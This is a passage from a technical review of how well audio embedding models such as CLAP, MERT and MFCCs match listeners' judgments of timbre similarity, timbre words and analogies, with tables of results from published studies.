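which is exact when the model's distances and the listeners' ratings follow a joint bell curve.

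| Model | Triplet agreement | Wrong pairs out of 78 | Rough correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 70.8–71.8% | 22–23 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Three FM networks | 68.1–71.3% | 22–25 | 0.54–0.62 |
| MFCCs | 68.7% | 24 | 0.55 |
| PANNs | 61.4% | 30 | 0.35 |
| Guessing | 50% | 39 | 0 |

These correlations are probably a little too high. The benchmark's margin leaves out near-ties, which are the hardest cases to get right.

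For a musician searching a library, CLAP is only slightly better than MFCCs, getting about one more comparison right in every 32. Part of that difference could be chance. The three FM networks processed audio with the same design and differed only in the network that processed the settings, yet their main embeddings scored 68.3%, 68.4% and 71.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The low score for PANNs is harder to dismiss because PANNs uses a slightly more powerful version of the FM networks' audio design. The gap of 7 to 10 points therefore probably comes from the training. This fits the earlier argument that learning to predict labels doesn't directly train a network to arrange sounds by similarity within a category. The FM networks did have a small advantage on one of the 21 sets, the one from 1995, because its sounds were also FM imitations of instruments.

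All of these models score well below what a perfect model could, given how much listeners disagree. By the formula above, the limits calculated earlier correspond to a triplet agreement of 90 to 96% with 24 listeners, and about 82% with six listeners who agree poorly. Disagreement between listeners therefore explains only part of the models' shortfall from perfect agreement.

### Where the errors are

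An average over all comparisons can overstate how well a model finds the nearest few sounds. *Acoustic Representations for Perceptual Timbre Similarity* (Vahidi, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a forerunner of the benchmark that counted only comparisons between the five sounds nearest to each reference. It tested MFCCs, scattering and OpenL3, a network trained to match sound with video. The table shows some of the results, with an unweighted average of the 16 sets listed in the paper.

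| Set | MFCCs | OpenL3 | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinet notes only | 71% | 77% | 88% |
| Grey's tones | 57% | 64% | 61% |
| Grey and Gordon's tones, some with swapped envelopes | 41% | 48% | 45% |
| Siedenburg's recordings | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| Siedenburg's chimeras | 68% | 69% | 61% |
| Recordings and chimeras mixed | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Average of 16 sets | 59% | 62% | 58% |

Among close neighbours, MFCCs got only 59% right on average, about ten points lower than on the later benchmark. Some of the errors must come from noise in the ratings, because neighbouring sounds have similar ratings and this version had no margin to exclude near-ties. But these comparisons determine which samples appear at the top of a search.

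The scores vary much more between sets than between methods. Vahidi and colleagues suggest that the clarinet set is easiest because all its sounds belong to one category, so listeners could only compare how they sounded. Alternatively, the clarinet sounds, which came from a computer simulation, may have varied in just a few smooth ways. MFCC scores for the same 11 instruments at three different pitches were 48%, 58% and 65%, so a score can change a lot even with the same instruments.

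All three methods did worse than guessing on Grey and Gordon's altered tones. The 16 sounds give only 160 comparisons among close neighbours, so this might be chance, but it might also mean that the methods handle hybrids poorly. The drop for the mixed set also fits Siedenburg's finding that musicians agreed less when comparing recordings with chimeras. Models could have trouble with such pairs because the ratings are less reliable, because the models' distances are wrong, or both.

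### Other kinds of sound

Studies of everyday sounds help show whether the problem is specific to instruments. *Discovering the perceptual space of natural sounds from similarity judgments* (Hicks, Medina and McDermott, 2024) used sound textures, which are fairly steady sounds such as rain. The 1,080 two-second excerpts came from online videos, and 213 people chose the odd one out from groups of three. Random guessing would match a third of their choices. Repeated judgments of 180 groups showed that even the best possible model could match only 68.5%, because people disagreed with each other.

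Averaged over all their layers, plain distances from the networks and an older model of texture matched 43% of people's choices, just over a quarter of the way from guessing to the maximum. Fitting a linear adjustment to the human judgments raised the average to 51%, about halfway. The best layers did better but still fell well short of the maximum.

Training also mattered here. Late layers of networks trained to recognize words or speakers did worse than those of a network trained to label environmental sounds. Hicks and colleagues suggest that recognizing speech requires a network to ignore background noise, which is mostly texture. But PANNs, which learned from the same collection of labelled environmental sounds, AudioSet, did badly on instrument notes. Training on labelled sounds can therefore help with one kind of similarity but do little for another.

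In the same study, a few dimensions were enough to predict the similarity judgments as well as the models could, whereas earlier research had needed many dimensions to synthesize realistic-sounding textures. People may use much less information when judging similarity than when judging realism. If so, a space could match similarity ratings and still leave out details that a generated sound needs to sound realistic.

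*Training on Ecologically Relevant Tasks Improves Alignment* (Seidle, Feather and McPherson-McNato, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. Fifty people rated the similarity of pairs of two-second clips of speech, music, impacts, textures and other sounds on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with cosine similarities from 17 networks. The reliability of the ratings, measured by splitting the listeners in half, was 0.93, which limits how well any model can match them. Networks trained on several tasks at once came close to that limit, while some others did worse than a simple model of patterns across frequency and time.

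There are two reasons not to expect the same success with timbre. The clips differed far more than instrument notes do, so a network can get many pairs right just by separating speech from music and impacts. The researchers also chose the pairs by dividing one multi-task network's similarity scores into eight ranges and sampling from each. The resulting wide spread of scores tends to raise that network's correlation with the ratings and may help similar networks too. They then used the best of each network's last three layers.

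### Whole music

For whole pieces of music, learned embeddings have a clearer advantage over hand-designed measurements. Grafinger and colleagues tested Jukebox on 879 groups of three excerpts where listeners had largely agreed on which of two excerpts was more similar to the third. Jukebox matched 81.5% of these judgments and an earlier network matched 80.5%, while two older methods built from hand-designed features matched 73% and 75%. On another collection, though, one of the older methods tied with Jukebox at 97%.

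These percentages aren't directly comparable with the timbre figures. Other researchers had cut 4,000 groups to these 879 by removing those with low agreement, which eliminated most of the hard cases. *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* shows how much the choice of comparisons matters. With excerpts from three different tracks, CLAP matched listeners on 71.9% of full mixes, 78.5% of drum parts and 64.2% of guitar parts. When one of the two candidates came from the same track as the reference, the comparisons were easier and CLAP's figures rose to between 87% and 95%.

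The advantage of learned embeddings also extends beyond Western music. *Cross-Cultural Music Similarity* (Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos, 2026) collected judgments from 125 people on 1,130 pairs of recordings from nine traditions, including Indian, Chinese and Middle Eastern ones. A CLAP model trained on music and speech matched the judgments best, and learned models generally did better than hand-designed measurements of rhythm, melody, harmony and timbre. Combining the two kinds worked better still, so the embeddings must have lacked some information that the measurements captured. An earlier paper, *Agreement among human and automated estimates of similarity*, compared algorithms with 62 Japanese listeners' ratings of 30 traditional songs from around the world and found low agreement throughout.

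Melody was the most useful of the hand-designed measurements in the 2026 comparison, so a model could do well on whole music without representing timbre accurately. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these qualities by asking 83 people with musical expertise which of two excerpts better matched a reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice or timbre. Participants could also answer "neither". They agreed less about timbre than about melody.

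CLAP's similarities partly followed the experts' choices for timbre, rhythm and voice in most of the material. But in 120 cases, both excerpts came from Stable Audio Open, a music generator that the researchers had tried to steer toward the reference. In these cases, the experts chose "neither" more than half the time and agreed little better than chance, and none of the similarity measures followed their choices closely (correlations from −0.11 to 0.21). The researchers attribute this to artifacts in the generated audio. A measure that works on ordinary recordings can therefore fail to match listeners' judgments of generated ones, though here the listeners had no clear shared judgment to match.

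### Asking models for ratings

Researchers can ask some models for a similarity rating instead of measuring distances. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, using GPT models that received only instrument names. They showed the model three example ratings, asked it to rate each pair of instruments ten times and averaged the answers. For 12 instruments, the best correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for colours. Timbre had the lowest correlation of the six modalities they tested.

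Even so, 0.42 is notable for a model that received no sound. It suggests that a model can partly match timbre ratings using only information about which instruments are related, so a modest correlation isn't good evidence that an audio network represents the sound itself. However, the timbre ratings came from published studies and could have been in the models' training data. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, similarly found that ChatGPT's ratings of instruments on verbal scales agreed well with people's for brightness but only partly overall.

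Newer models accept audio directly, but the closest evidence on their reliability as raters concerns invented words, not instruments. People tend to hear "bouba" as rounded and "kiki" as pointed. In *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), the model MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded in 90% of trials, but it also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. Another model, Qwen3-Omni, changed its answers with the order of the options, and answered "rounded" 89% of the time when that option came first. Anyone who asks such a model for timbre ratings should play each pair in both orders, reverse the scale in half the trials, and include some identical pairs.

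## Whether timbre concepts carry over to new sounds

Someone who learns the word "woody" from a few clarinet notes can then apply it to a marimba. A model whose distances match listeners' similarity ratings won't necessarily apply the word to the same sounds as people do, because the ratings compare whole sounds and "woody" describes only one quality.

### From distance to generalization

Roger Shepard's law of generalization connects distances with concepts. It holds that the probability of extending what you have learned about one thing to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

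g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance on a map such as a timbre space, and k sets how quickly generalization falls with distance. If k is 0.69, the probability of generalizing halves with each unit of distance. A person who has learned that one sound is woody would apply the word to a sound 1 unit away 50% of the time, 2 units away 25% of the time, and 4 units away 6% of the time.

If the law holds, a model has to get the relative sizes of distances right, not just their order. Suppose a model squares the distances in this example to get 1, 4 and 16. Its rank correlation with listeners is still perfect, but the predicted probabilities are now 50%, 6% and about 0.002%, so listeners would rarely be expected to use the word for any sound but the nearest. Errors in the distances between very different sounds matter much less, since changing a distance from 8 to 10 only lowers the probability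 from 0.4% to 0.1%.

The value of k also depends on the set of sounds. In *Perspectives on the Contribution of Timbre to Musical Structure*, McAdams (1999) describes experiments in which listeners rated some pairs as less different when the set contained both fast and slow attacks than when it contained only one kind. He thinks they heard the sounds the same way but spread the nine-point scale over a wider range. A value of k estimated from one set of ratings may therefore be wrong for another.

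### Timbre analogies

A concept can also be a relation, such as "the same but brighter". In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed a geometric test for relations, which they tried on the names of animals. If A is to B as C is to D, the step from C to D should be the same as the step from A to B:

D = C + B − A

Suppose a map has brightness on one axis and sharpness of attack on the other, with sound A at (1, 2), sound B at (3, 1) and sound C at (2, 4). Going from A to B adds 2 to brightness and subtracts 1 from sharpness. The same step from C leads to (4, 3), and the four points form a parallelogram.

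Ehresman (1977), in *A Parallelogram Model of Timbre Analogies*, tried this with 15 of the synthesized instrument tones that John Grey had made for his timbre map. Five people with musical training and five without rated every pair. Their ratings gave a two-dimensional map, with brightness on one axis and the onset timing of the upper harmonics on the other.

Nine of the ten listeners then solved 40 analogies. For half of these, Ehresman picked three tones (A, B and C) at random, calculated the ideal point for the fourth, and chose four tones at increasing distances from that point as the options. The other half were the same analogies with B and C swapped, which doesn't change the ideal point. For each analogy, they ranked the four options from best to worst.

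| Option | Ranked best | Ranked worst | Ranked best, predicted from Shepard's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the ideal point | 42% | 12% | 38% |
| Next nearest | 32% | 18% | 28% |
| Third nearest | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Farthest | 9% | 50% | 14% |

Guessing would give each option 25%. The last column uses Ehresman's estimate of k, 1.33, and assumes that neighbouring options were exactly 0.25 units apart. Each option's share is its value of g divided by the sum of g for all four options. The real preferences fell off more steeply than these shares, probably because Ehresman estimated k after removing the options that nobody ranked best.

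Listeners could have produced a similar pattern without judging relations, for example by choosing the option that sounded most like B. Ehresman compared the explanations by correlating each option's distances with how often listeners ranked it best. The correlation was −0.52 for distance from the ideal point, −0.39 for distance from B, and −0.39 for distance from the ideal point along the brightness axis alone. This favours the parallelogram, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair because Ehresman had spaced the options evenly by their distance from the ideal point and didn't control the other distances.

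The 42% success rate may also understate how well the idea works, because the map's distances had a correlation of only 0.62 with the ratings used to make it, and there was usually no tone at the ideal point. Musical training made little difference. Trained listeners ranked the nearest option best 41% of the time, and the others 44%.

McAdams and Cunibile (1992), in *Perception of Timbral Analogies*, used Carol Krumhansl's map of 21 synthesized sounds to test the length and direction of the step separately. Listeners heard the same A, B and C with two different endings and chose the better one. An ending could be close to the ideal point, about the right distance from C but in the wrong direction, in the right direction but at least 1.8 times too far, or wrong in both distance and direction. Each kind of comparison had five versions, with sounds from different parts of the map.

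Composers of electronic music and people without musical training both tended to choose as the parallelogram predicts. McAdams reports, without giving percentages, that this tendency was much stronger among the composers and that everyone found the task hard. He also says that the prediction failed for some of the five versions. He attributes this to specificities, the qualities peculiar to one sound, which the researchers had left out when they calculated the ideal points.

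Specificities are a problem for the idea of a timbre analogy. If A is a clarinet with a distinctive hollow tone and B is a trombone, part of the change from A to B is the loss of hollowness. A sound C that was never hollow can't change in the same way, so no D completes the analogy. Adding a separate axis for hollowness to the map doesn't help, because C + B − A then gives D a negative amount of hollowness. McAdams suggests that composers who want to use timbre analogies may have to rely on synthesized sounds designed to have no specificities.

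Differences in how people weigh the dimensions matter less. Stretching an axis moves the ideal point with the other points, so they still form a parallelogram. But it can change which available sound is nearest to the ideal point. In the earlier example, a sound at (4, 4) is closer to the ideal point (4, 3) than a sound at (5.5, 3) is. Doubling the attack axis puts the first sound 2 units away and leaves the second at 1.5, so the second becomes the answer.

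Researchers could give a network the same test by calculating C + B − A from its embeddings of Ehresman's tones and checking whether the nearest option is the one listeners preferred. A high alignment score would not guarantee that the network passes, because the usual scores compare the distances between sounds and ignore the directions.

### Recognizing an instrument at another pitch

Most timbre maps cover a single pitch, so they can't show how far a concept like "trombone" extends across an instrument's range. In *Timbral cues for learning to generalize musical instrument identity across pitch register*, McAdams, Thoret and colleagues (2023) taught nonmusicians to name 11 instruments and then tested them on notes from each instrument's full range. One group learned from middle C alone. Two groups learned from five notes spanning the octave around it, and one of these was tested on three-note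 sequences instead of single notes. Twenty-five people in each group passed the training.

For some of the instruments, the table shows the range over which people's success rate stayed above three quarters of its peak for that instrument. The table averages over the three groups.

| Instrument | Semitones | Share of the range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tubular bells | 21 | 100% |
| Cello | 42 | 82% |
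| Clarinet | 27 | 69% |
| Tuba | 18 | 60% |
| Guitar | 21 | 50% |
| Tenor saxophone | 9 | 30% |
| English horn | 6 | 22% |
| Harp | 15 | 19% |

The cello and tubular bells may have done well because the list had no similar instruments. The cello was the only bowed instrument, and the bells were the only clearly inharmonic one, so a single cue was enough to identify either at any pitch. Adding a viola might have considerably narrowed the range of pitches at which the cello could be identified.

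Recognition depended on more than distance from the training notes. People named the tuba best on low notes they had never heard in training and worst on high notes close to the ones they had heard, presumably because they already knew what a tuba normally sounds like. McAdams and colleagues also compared success rates with acoustic distance from middle C, using four kinds of spectral description. The distances fit the success rates well for some instruments and poorly for others, and none of the four descriptions was clearly the best.

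People confused the harp with the guitar, and the harp's highest notes with the vibraphone and marimba, but they didn't confuse plucked or struck instruments with blown or bowed ones. This matches the gap between these two groups on many timbre maps.

People who trained on five notes did not score significantly differently on the test from people who trained on middle C alone. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that people learn how timbre changes with pitch and extrapolate. But 15 of the 40 people who trained on middle C failed the training, compared with 5 of the 55 who trained on five notes. Those who passed in the middle C group were probably better than average at the task, which could have hidden a real benefit of hearing more notes.

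Other experiments they review suggest that listeners can ignore pitch differences of up to about an octave when comparing timbre. Jeremy Marozeau and colleagues found that people could do this when asked to, and that timbre maps made at three pitches were similar. Stephen Handel and Molly Erickson found that when two notes from one instrument were more than an octave apart, people tended to judge them to be from different instruments. Musicians in a later study could judge correctly even when the notes were more than two octaves apart.

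Networks can also make the opposite mistake and group sounds by their notes instead of their instrument. *MuseTimbre* (2026) reports a test in which a network is given a recording and has to find another of the same instrument playing different notes. At least one of the wrong answers is a recording of another instrument playing exactly the same notes as the original. A CLAP encoder that the researchers trained further for transferring timbre between recordings did far better than three existing networks, including MERT and Music2Latent.

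The researchers propose their encoder as a measure of timbre similarity that isn't affected by pitch. But their test treats the instrument's identity as the correct answer, and people's judgments don't always match it. An encoder that puts every harp note in the same place would be ideal for the test but disagree with listeners who hear the highest notes as a vibraphone.

### Directions for words

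The simplest way to estimate a sound's brightness with a text-matching model such as CLAP is to compute the cosine similarity between the sound's embedding and the embedding of the word "bright". Deng and colleagues did this for the 61 instruments and 16 terms described earlier. The average correlation with listeners' judgments was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, the best of the four models, and between −0.011 and 0.027 for the others. Correlations were positive for 12 of the terms with LAION-CLAP and for seven with each of the other models.

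They also tested the reverse, whether a model ranks the 16 terms for a given instrument as listeners do. LAION-CLAP's average correlation was 0.162 for the 37 Chinese instruments but only 0.027 for the 24 Western ones. This difference is hard to explain, because its training recordings are unlikely to have favoured Chinese instruments. The test recordings also varied in pitch, loudness and recording conditions, any of which could have affected the similarities.

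Results for a single word can be much better or worse. Czedik-Eysenberg and Reuter (2025), in *Evaluating Timbre-Related Audio Descriptors Across Different Libraries and Multimodal Embeddings*, asked 31 people to rate 40 notes from 20 instruments for brightness, roughness and percussiveness. They compared the ratings with five versions of LAION-CLAP, which differ mainly in their training data.

| | Five versions of CLAP | Best acoustic measurement |
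|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.02 to 0.65 | 0.79 (pitch) |
| Roughness | −0.07 to 0.23 | 0.82 (a roughness formula) |
| Percussiveness | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.71 (difference in loudness between the percussive and harmonic parts) |

The version with a correlation of 0.02 for "bright" had the highest correlation for "percussive", so no version was best for every concept. Noisy ratings can't explain the poor results for roughness. Individuals agreed only moderately about roughness (the average correlation between two people was 0.33), but the average rating of 31 people was reliable, and a formula applied to the waveform predicted it well.

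Pitch was the best predictor of brightness ratings when the notes varied in pitch. Among notes at the same pitch, its correlation with the ratings was only −0.16, as expected, because pitch barely varied. People therefore use "bright" partly for high notes, and a brightness scale developed on a single pitch may not match how they use the word for a whole sample library.

Comparing a sound with a single word may also be the wrong approach. The embedding of a piano note reflects the instrument, the loudness and the room it was recorded in, and these can affect its similarity to "bright" more than the note's brightness does. Subtracting the embedding of "dark" from that of "bright" gives a direction to compare sounds with instead, which removes some of this influence.

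*Text2FX* (2024) compared two ways of adjusting audio effects to suit a written prompt. The direct method made the processed sound's embedding as similar as possible to the prompt's. The directional method made the sound's embedding change in the same direction as the change from one prompt to another. The directional method achieved the intended change in 10 of 12 categories of prompt, and the direct method in 5. The direct method did very well in some categories and very badly in others, while the directional method usually made subtle or moderate changes in the right direction.

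Hebbar and McFee (2026), in *Investigating Timbre Representations in CLAP Across Modalities via Perturbations*, looked for directions that correspond to timbre concepts in CLAP's text embeddings and, separately, in its sound embeddings. Both kinds of embedding moved steadily along their own directions, but timbre varied more linearly in the sound embeddings. The text and sound directions were partly aligned, so moving a sound's embedding along a direction found from text can have some of the intended effect. Some directions closely matched spectral measurements related to perception, but others did not.

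#### Does a direction work on different sounds?

A direction that represents brightness in general should work for a guitar as well as a piano. Deng and colleagues tested this with equalization, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and with reverberation. A crowdsourced collection called SocialFX supplied typical effect settings for 20 words of each kind. The researchers applied each setting at five strengths to a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble, then measured the change in the sound's similarity to the word:

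Δ = sim(word, processed sound) − sim(word, original sound)

If a model represents the word well, Δ should rise as the effect gets stronger. It did so in 78% of cases for MuQ-MuLan, a model trained on music, and in 72 to 73% of cases for the two CLAP models. But even for MuQ-MuLan, which had the best result, Δ rose on all three sources for only 19 of the 40 words (47.5%). The share was 42.5% for the CLAP models and 22.5% for OpenFLAM, the remaining model.

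If each source had a 78.3% chance of moving the right way regardless of the others, all three would do so 48% of the time (0.783³), which is close to MuQ-MuLan's 47.5%. MuQ-MuLan's success with a word on the guitar therefore hardly predicted its success with that word on the piano. The same is true when the two effects are taken separately. For the CLAP models, all three sources moved the right way slightly more often than this calculation predicts, 42.5% of the time against 37 or 38%.

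Most of the models were more consistent across the sources for reverberation words than for equalization words. MuQ-MuLan was consistent for 65% of the reverberation words but only 30% of the equalization words. The most reliable words overall were "haunting", "deep", "church", "spacious", "distorted" and "echo". Several of these name a place or an event that someone might mention when describing a recording, which could be why models trained on descriptions learned them. OpenFLAM, however, was consistent for none of the reverberation words but for 45% of the equalization words, the highest equalization score of the four models.

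Some of the failures may come from the test rather than the models, because Deng and colleagues didn't ask listeners whether each processed sound had the intended quality. A setting that makes many sounds "warm" may do little to a piano recording that has little energy at the frequencies it boosts, and a model would be right not to move that recording toward "warm".

In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) used acoustic measurements instead of words. They trained small programs called probes to predict these measurements from CLAP's embeddings of noise, speech, single notes and songs. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in an embedding, so its weights define a direction. They scored the probes with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

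On single notes from instruments left out of probe training, a linear probe predicted the spectral centroid with an R² of 0.43, while a small neural network reached 0.90. The linear probe was useless on the other collections. The researchers conclude that CLAP generally encodes the centroid along a curve, which a single direction cannot capture.

Two details count against this conclusion. Expressing the centroid in semitones instead of hertz, which only takes its logarithm, raised the linear probe's R² to 0.73 for single notes and to between 0.36 and 0.97 elsewhere. Several of the scores in hertz were also below −1, far worse than predicting the average, which a linear probe can always do by setting its weights to zero. Scores this low suggest that the probe's training hadn't finished.

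Their comparison of directions is more relevant to generalization. The direction for the centroid in semitones differed greatly between collections, while the directions for reverberation were more alike. Most pairs of reverberation directions had cosine similarities of 0.17 to 0.46, and the pair from the two song collections had 0.86. Random directions would average about 0.035. The greater similarity of the reverberation directions agrees with the stronger results for reverberation words.

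The centroid direction reflects pitch as well as brightness, because the researchers varied the centroid of real recordings by shifting their pitch. They also tested each probe only on the collection it was trained on. Two probes with different weights can make similar predictions if the numbers in the embedding are correlated, so applying the single-note probe to speech would better test whether the concept carries over.

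### Trained predictors

If the word "rough" is a poor guide to roughness in CLAP, the embedding might still contain the information. Chasle Cauchy, Tailleur and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Timbre Traits for Interpretable Assessment of Musical Sound Synthesizers*, tested this with 20 traits, such as woody, hollow and percussive. They left the network as it was and trained a single extra layer to predict each trait:

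predicted trait = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the embedding, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity with a word has nearly the same form, since for embeddings of equal length it is a weighted sum. Its weights come from the word's embedding, which the text encoder produces, whereas w is determined by people's ratings.

To test the predictor on new sounds, the researchers trained it on 30 of the 31 rated instruments, applied it to the one left out, and repeated this for every instrument. The predictions had a correlation of 0.663 with the average ratings, compared with only 0.101 for similarity to the words. Adding hidden layers made the predictions worse for new instruments, so simple directions carried over better than more flexible combinations.

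The other networks, which have no text encoder, reached 0.578 (MERT) and 0.581 (VGGish). Individual people's ratings correlated with the average at 0.698, though a perfect predictor would score higher.

The comparison between 0.663 and 0.101 probably exaggerates how much the embedding contains. The researchers calculated each correlation over all 620 combinations of trait and instrument together, and some traits may get higher ratings than others for almost every instrument. Suppose half the traits average 5 and half average 3, and individual instruments vary around these averages by about 1. A program that gave every instrument the same 20 averages, regardless of its sound, would score 0.71. The trained layer can learn such averages through b, but similarity to a word has no way to include them. Calculating a separate correlation for each trait, as Deng and colleagues do, would remove this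 advantage.

The ratings were also of imagined sounds. Musicians read an instrument's name, imagined a typical note and rated it, and the researchers gave the same 20 ratings to every recording of that instrument. Timbre and Orchestration's *Timbre Semantic Associations Vary both Between and Within Instruments* had 540 people rate actual low, middle and high notes from eight instruments, and the words they chose varied even within a single instrument. The predictor's training treats all variation within an instrument as error.

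Still, the predictor detected some real faults in sounds that were new to it. Chasle Cauchy and colleagues applied it to TokenSynth, a neural synthesizer. It predicted a percussiveness of only 0.32 for a synthesized wood block, while musicians' ratings put a wood block at about 0.93. The synthesized note was sustained, whereas a real one dies away at once. A low resonance prediction for a cello also led them to a note that the synthesizer had rendered as plucked instead of bowed. They selected these examples for their large errors, so the examples don't show how often the predictor is right.

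Language models that receive only text are a useful comparison. GPT models given only instrument names partly matched listeners' similarity ratings, and ChatGPT's ratings on verbal scales agreed with people's most closely for brightness. Czedik-Eysenberg and Reuter, who also consider Arthur Flexer's later work on music similarity, call the evidence from such studies mixed.

A text-only model could attempt the same task as the musicians who imagined their sounds. If it matched their ratings as well as the trained CLAP predictor did, the predictor's score would be weak evidence about hearing, since it would be enough to recognize the instrument and recall how people usually describe it. Chasle Cauchy and colleagues didn't include this comparison. Ratings of individual notes would separate hearing timbre from recognizing the instrument, because a model given only the name "clarinet" must give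 the same answer for a dark low note and a shrill high one.

### Three readings of a mismatch

When a model and listeners disagree about brightness, the model may lack the concept, it may give brightness a different weight, or the method of reading brightness from the embedding may be faulty. These call for different remedies. A few tests can help tell them apart:

| Explanation | Distances match ratings | A trained predictor finds brightness in new sounds | Similarity to "bright" works |
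|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness is missing | no | no | no |
| Brightness has the wrong weight | no | yes | perhaps |
| The word's embedding is in the wrong place | yes | yes | no |

Loudness is the clearest case of a missing concept. Some of the networks that Martel and colleagues examined adjust every recording to the same level before processing it, so no probe can recover how loud it was. It is harder to show that a quality of timbre is missing, because a probe can also fail if it had too few examples or if its training went wrong, as may have happened with the centroid probes. OpenFLAM's failure with reverberation words is even weaker evidence, because only the words were tested and a trained predictor might still recover the information.

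When adjusting the dimensions of a model's space brings its distances closer to people's judgments, a plausible explanation is that the model weights those dimensions differently than people do. This could be true of the sound textures described earlier, where a linear adjustment closed part of the gap. Pitch could cause the same kind of mismatch. An encoder that almost ignores pitch would match instruments well across registers, but it would give pitch too little weight to predict which sounds people call bright.

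The evidence about words mostly suggests that CLAP's readout is faulty. In one version, similarity to "bright" was unrelated to listeners' ratings of brightness (0.02), yet with a trained layer the same version predicted the 20 traits with a correlation of 0.631. The two figures come from different sounds and ratings, and the second has the problems already mentioned. But the probes recovered the spectral centroid of notes from unfamiliar instruments, which supports the same interpretation without relying on instrument names or imagined sounds.

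A trained predictor can also score well by identifying the instrument rather than the timbre. It might learn that brass instruments are "brassy" and rate every trombone note that way, however metallic the note sounds. Comparing its predictions with listeners' ratings for the same trombone played with and without a mute would show whether it responds to the timbre or only to the instrument.

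## What happens when a space is fitted to human judgments

If a network represents brightness but gives it too little weight, researchers can increase that weight without changing the network. They can also include listeners' ratings in training, so that the network learns a different space from the start. Either method can bring distances closer to the ratings used for fitting. It is harder to show that the distances also improve for other sounds, or that the model gets better at other tasks.

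### Learning a metric

Metric learning keeps a model's features and looks for a better way to measure distance between them. The usual formula is

d² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

where x and y are the embeddings of two sounds and M is a square table of weights. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, d is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A larger number on the diagonal makes one feature count for more, and the numbers off the diagonal apply to pairs of features.

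Suppose a model has two features, brightness and sharpness of attack, and places sound A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 3). Listeners rate A and B as 4 apart, A and C as 3 apart, and B and C as 5 apart. The Euclidean distances are 2, 3 and 3.6, so the model underrates brightness. Putting 4 and 1 on the diagonal of M gives

d² = 4 × (difference in brightness)² + (difference in attack)²

and the distances become 4, 3 and 5, exactly as rated. Replacing the two zeros in M with ones would add a term for the two features together. Sounds that differ in the same direction on both features would move further apart, and sounds that differ in opposite directions, like B and C, would move closer.

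The perfect fit proves very little, because M has three adjustable numbers here and can reproduce any three ratings that obey the triangle inequality. Only a fourth sound would test whether the weights are right. The problem is worse for larger embeddings, since M has 131,328 adjustable entries for an embedding of 512 numbers, about 50 for every rating in the benchmark that Tian and colleagues assembled. Researchers can reduce these to 512 by adjusting only the diagonal, which leaves one weight per feature.

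### Refitting seventeen sets of ratings

In *Learning metrics on spectrotemporal modulations reveals the perception of musical instrument timbre*, Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues (2020) re-analysed 17 sets of ratings published between 1977 and 2016, and could only partly replicate the original results. They then fitted weights to the output of a model of hearing, which divides a sound into 128 frequency channels and measures how quickly its energy fluctuates across frequency and over time. With 11 settings for frequency and 22 for time, the model produces 30,976 features. They fitted the weights to maximise the correlation between distances and ratings.

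Thoret and colleagues found that some acoustic qualities mattered in general and others only in particular experiments. This fits the timbre maps, but it is also a reason for caution about using a single metric for all instruments, because weights fitted to one experiment partly depend on which sounds the experimenters chose.

In *On the Robustness of Musical Timbre Perception Models*, Pascal and Lagrange (2024) fitted weights to other representations of the same 17 sets. They joined 13 lists of 768 numbers from the music model MERT into one list of 9,984. The table shows the share of the variation in the ratings that the weighted distances explained (the squared correlation).

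| Set | 128 frequency channels | 30,976 features of the hearing model | 9,984 numbers from MERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey's tones | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| McAdams's 18 synthesized tones | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Lakatos, percussion | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Simulated clarinet | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Siedenburg, recordings | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Siedenburg, chimeras | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Siedenburg, mixed, first group | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
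| Siedenburg, mixed, second group | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Median of all 17 sets | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Pascal and Lagrange conclude that recent embeddings with fitted weights can explain almost all the variation in the ratings. However, they tested the weights on the same pairs they had used to fit them. Each set has 11 to 20 sounds, and so 55 to 190 pairs, while the MERT embedding had 9,984 weights to fit.

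Some of the fit on the mixed set must come from weights that captured noise, or habits peculiar to one group of musicians. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so a perfect model of what the groups share should explain about 94% of the variation in either group's ratings. The MERT distances explained 100% for both, to two decimal places.

The number of weights doesn't fully explain the fit. For Siedenburg's 14 recordings, which make 91 pairs, CLAP reached 0.76 with 1,024 weights, while time-frequency scattering reached only 0.31 with 2,204. Averaging the 13 lists from MERT instead of joining them left 768 weights, and the fit fell to 0.11. CLAP's features may therefore suit the task better than scattering's. But the search can stop at weights that are better than similar ones without being the best overall, so a low figure doesn't prove that the features lack the information.

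Pascal and Lagrange also tested how unreliable ratings affect the method. They added random noise to the ratings, fitted the weights to the noisy ratings, and checked how well the resulting distances explained the original ones. The joined MERT features did best with a little noise, but the hearing model's performance fell more slowly at high noise levels. CLAP did fairly well throughout.

This is useful for choosing a representation, but a program that only memorized the noisy ratings could also do well when the noise is small. If the original ratings run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then at the lowest noise level in the test, a standard deviation of 0.1, the memorized ratings would explain 86% of the variation in the originals (0.0625/0.0725).

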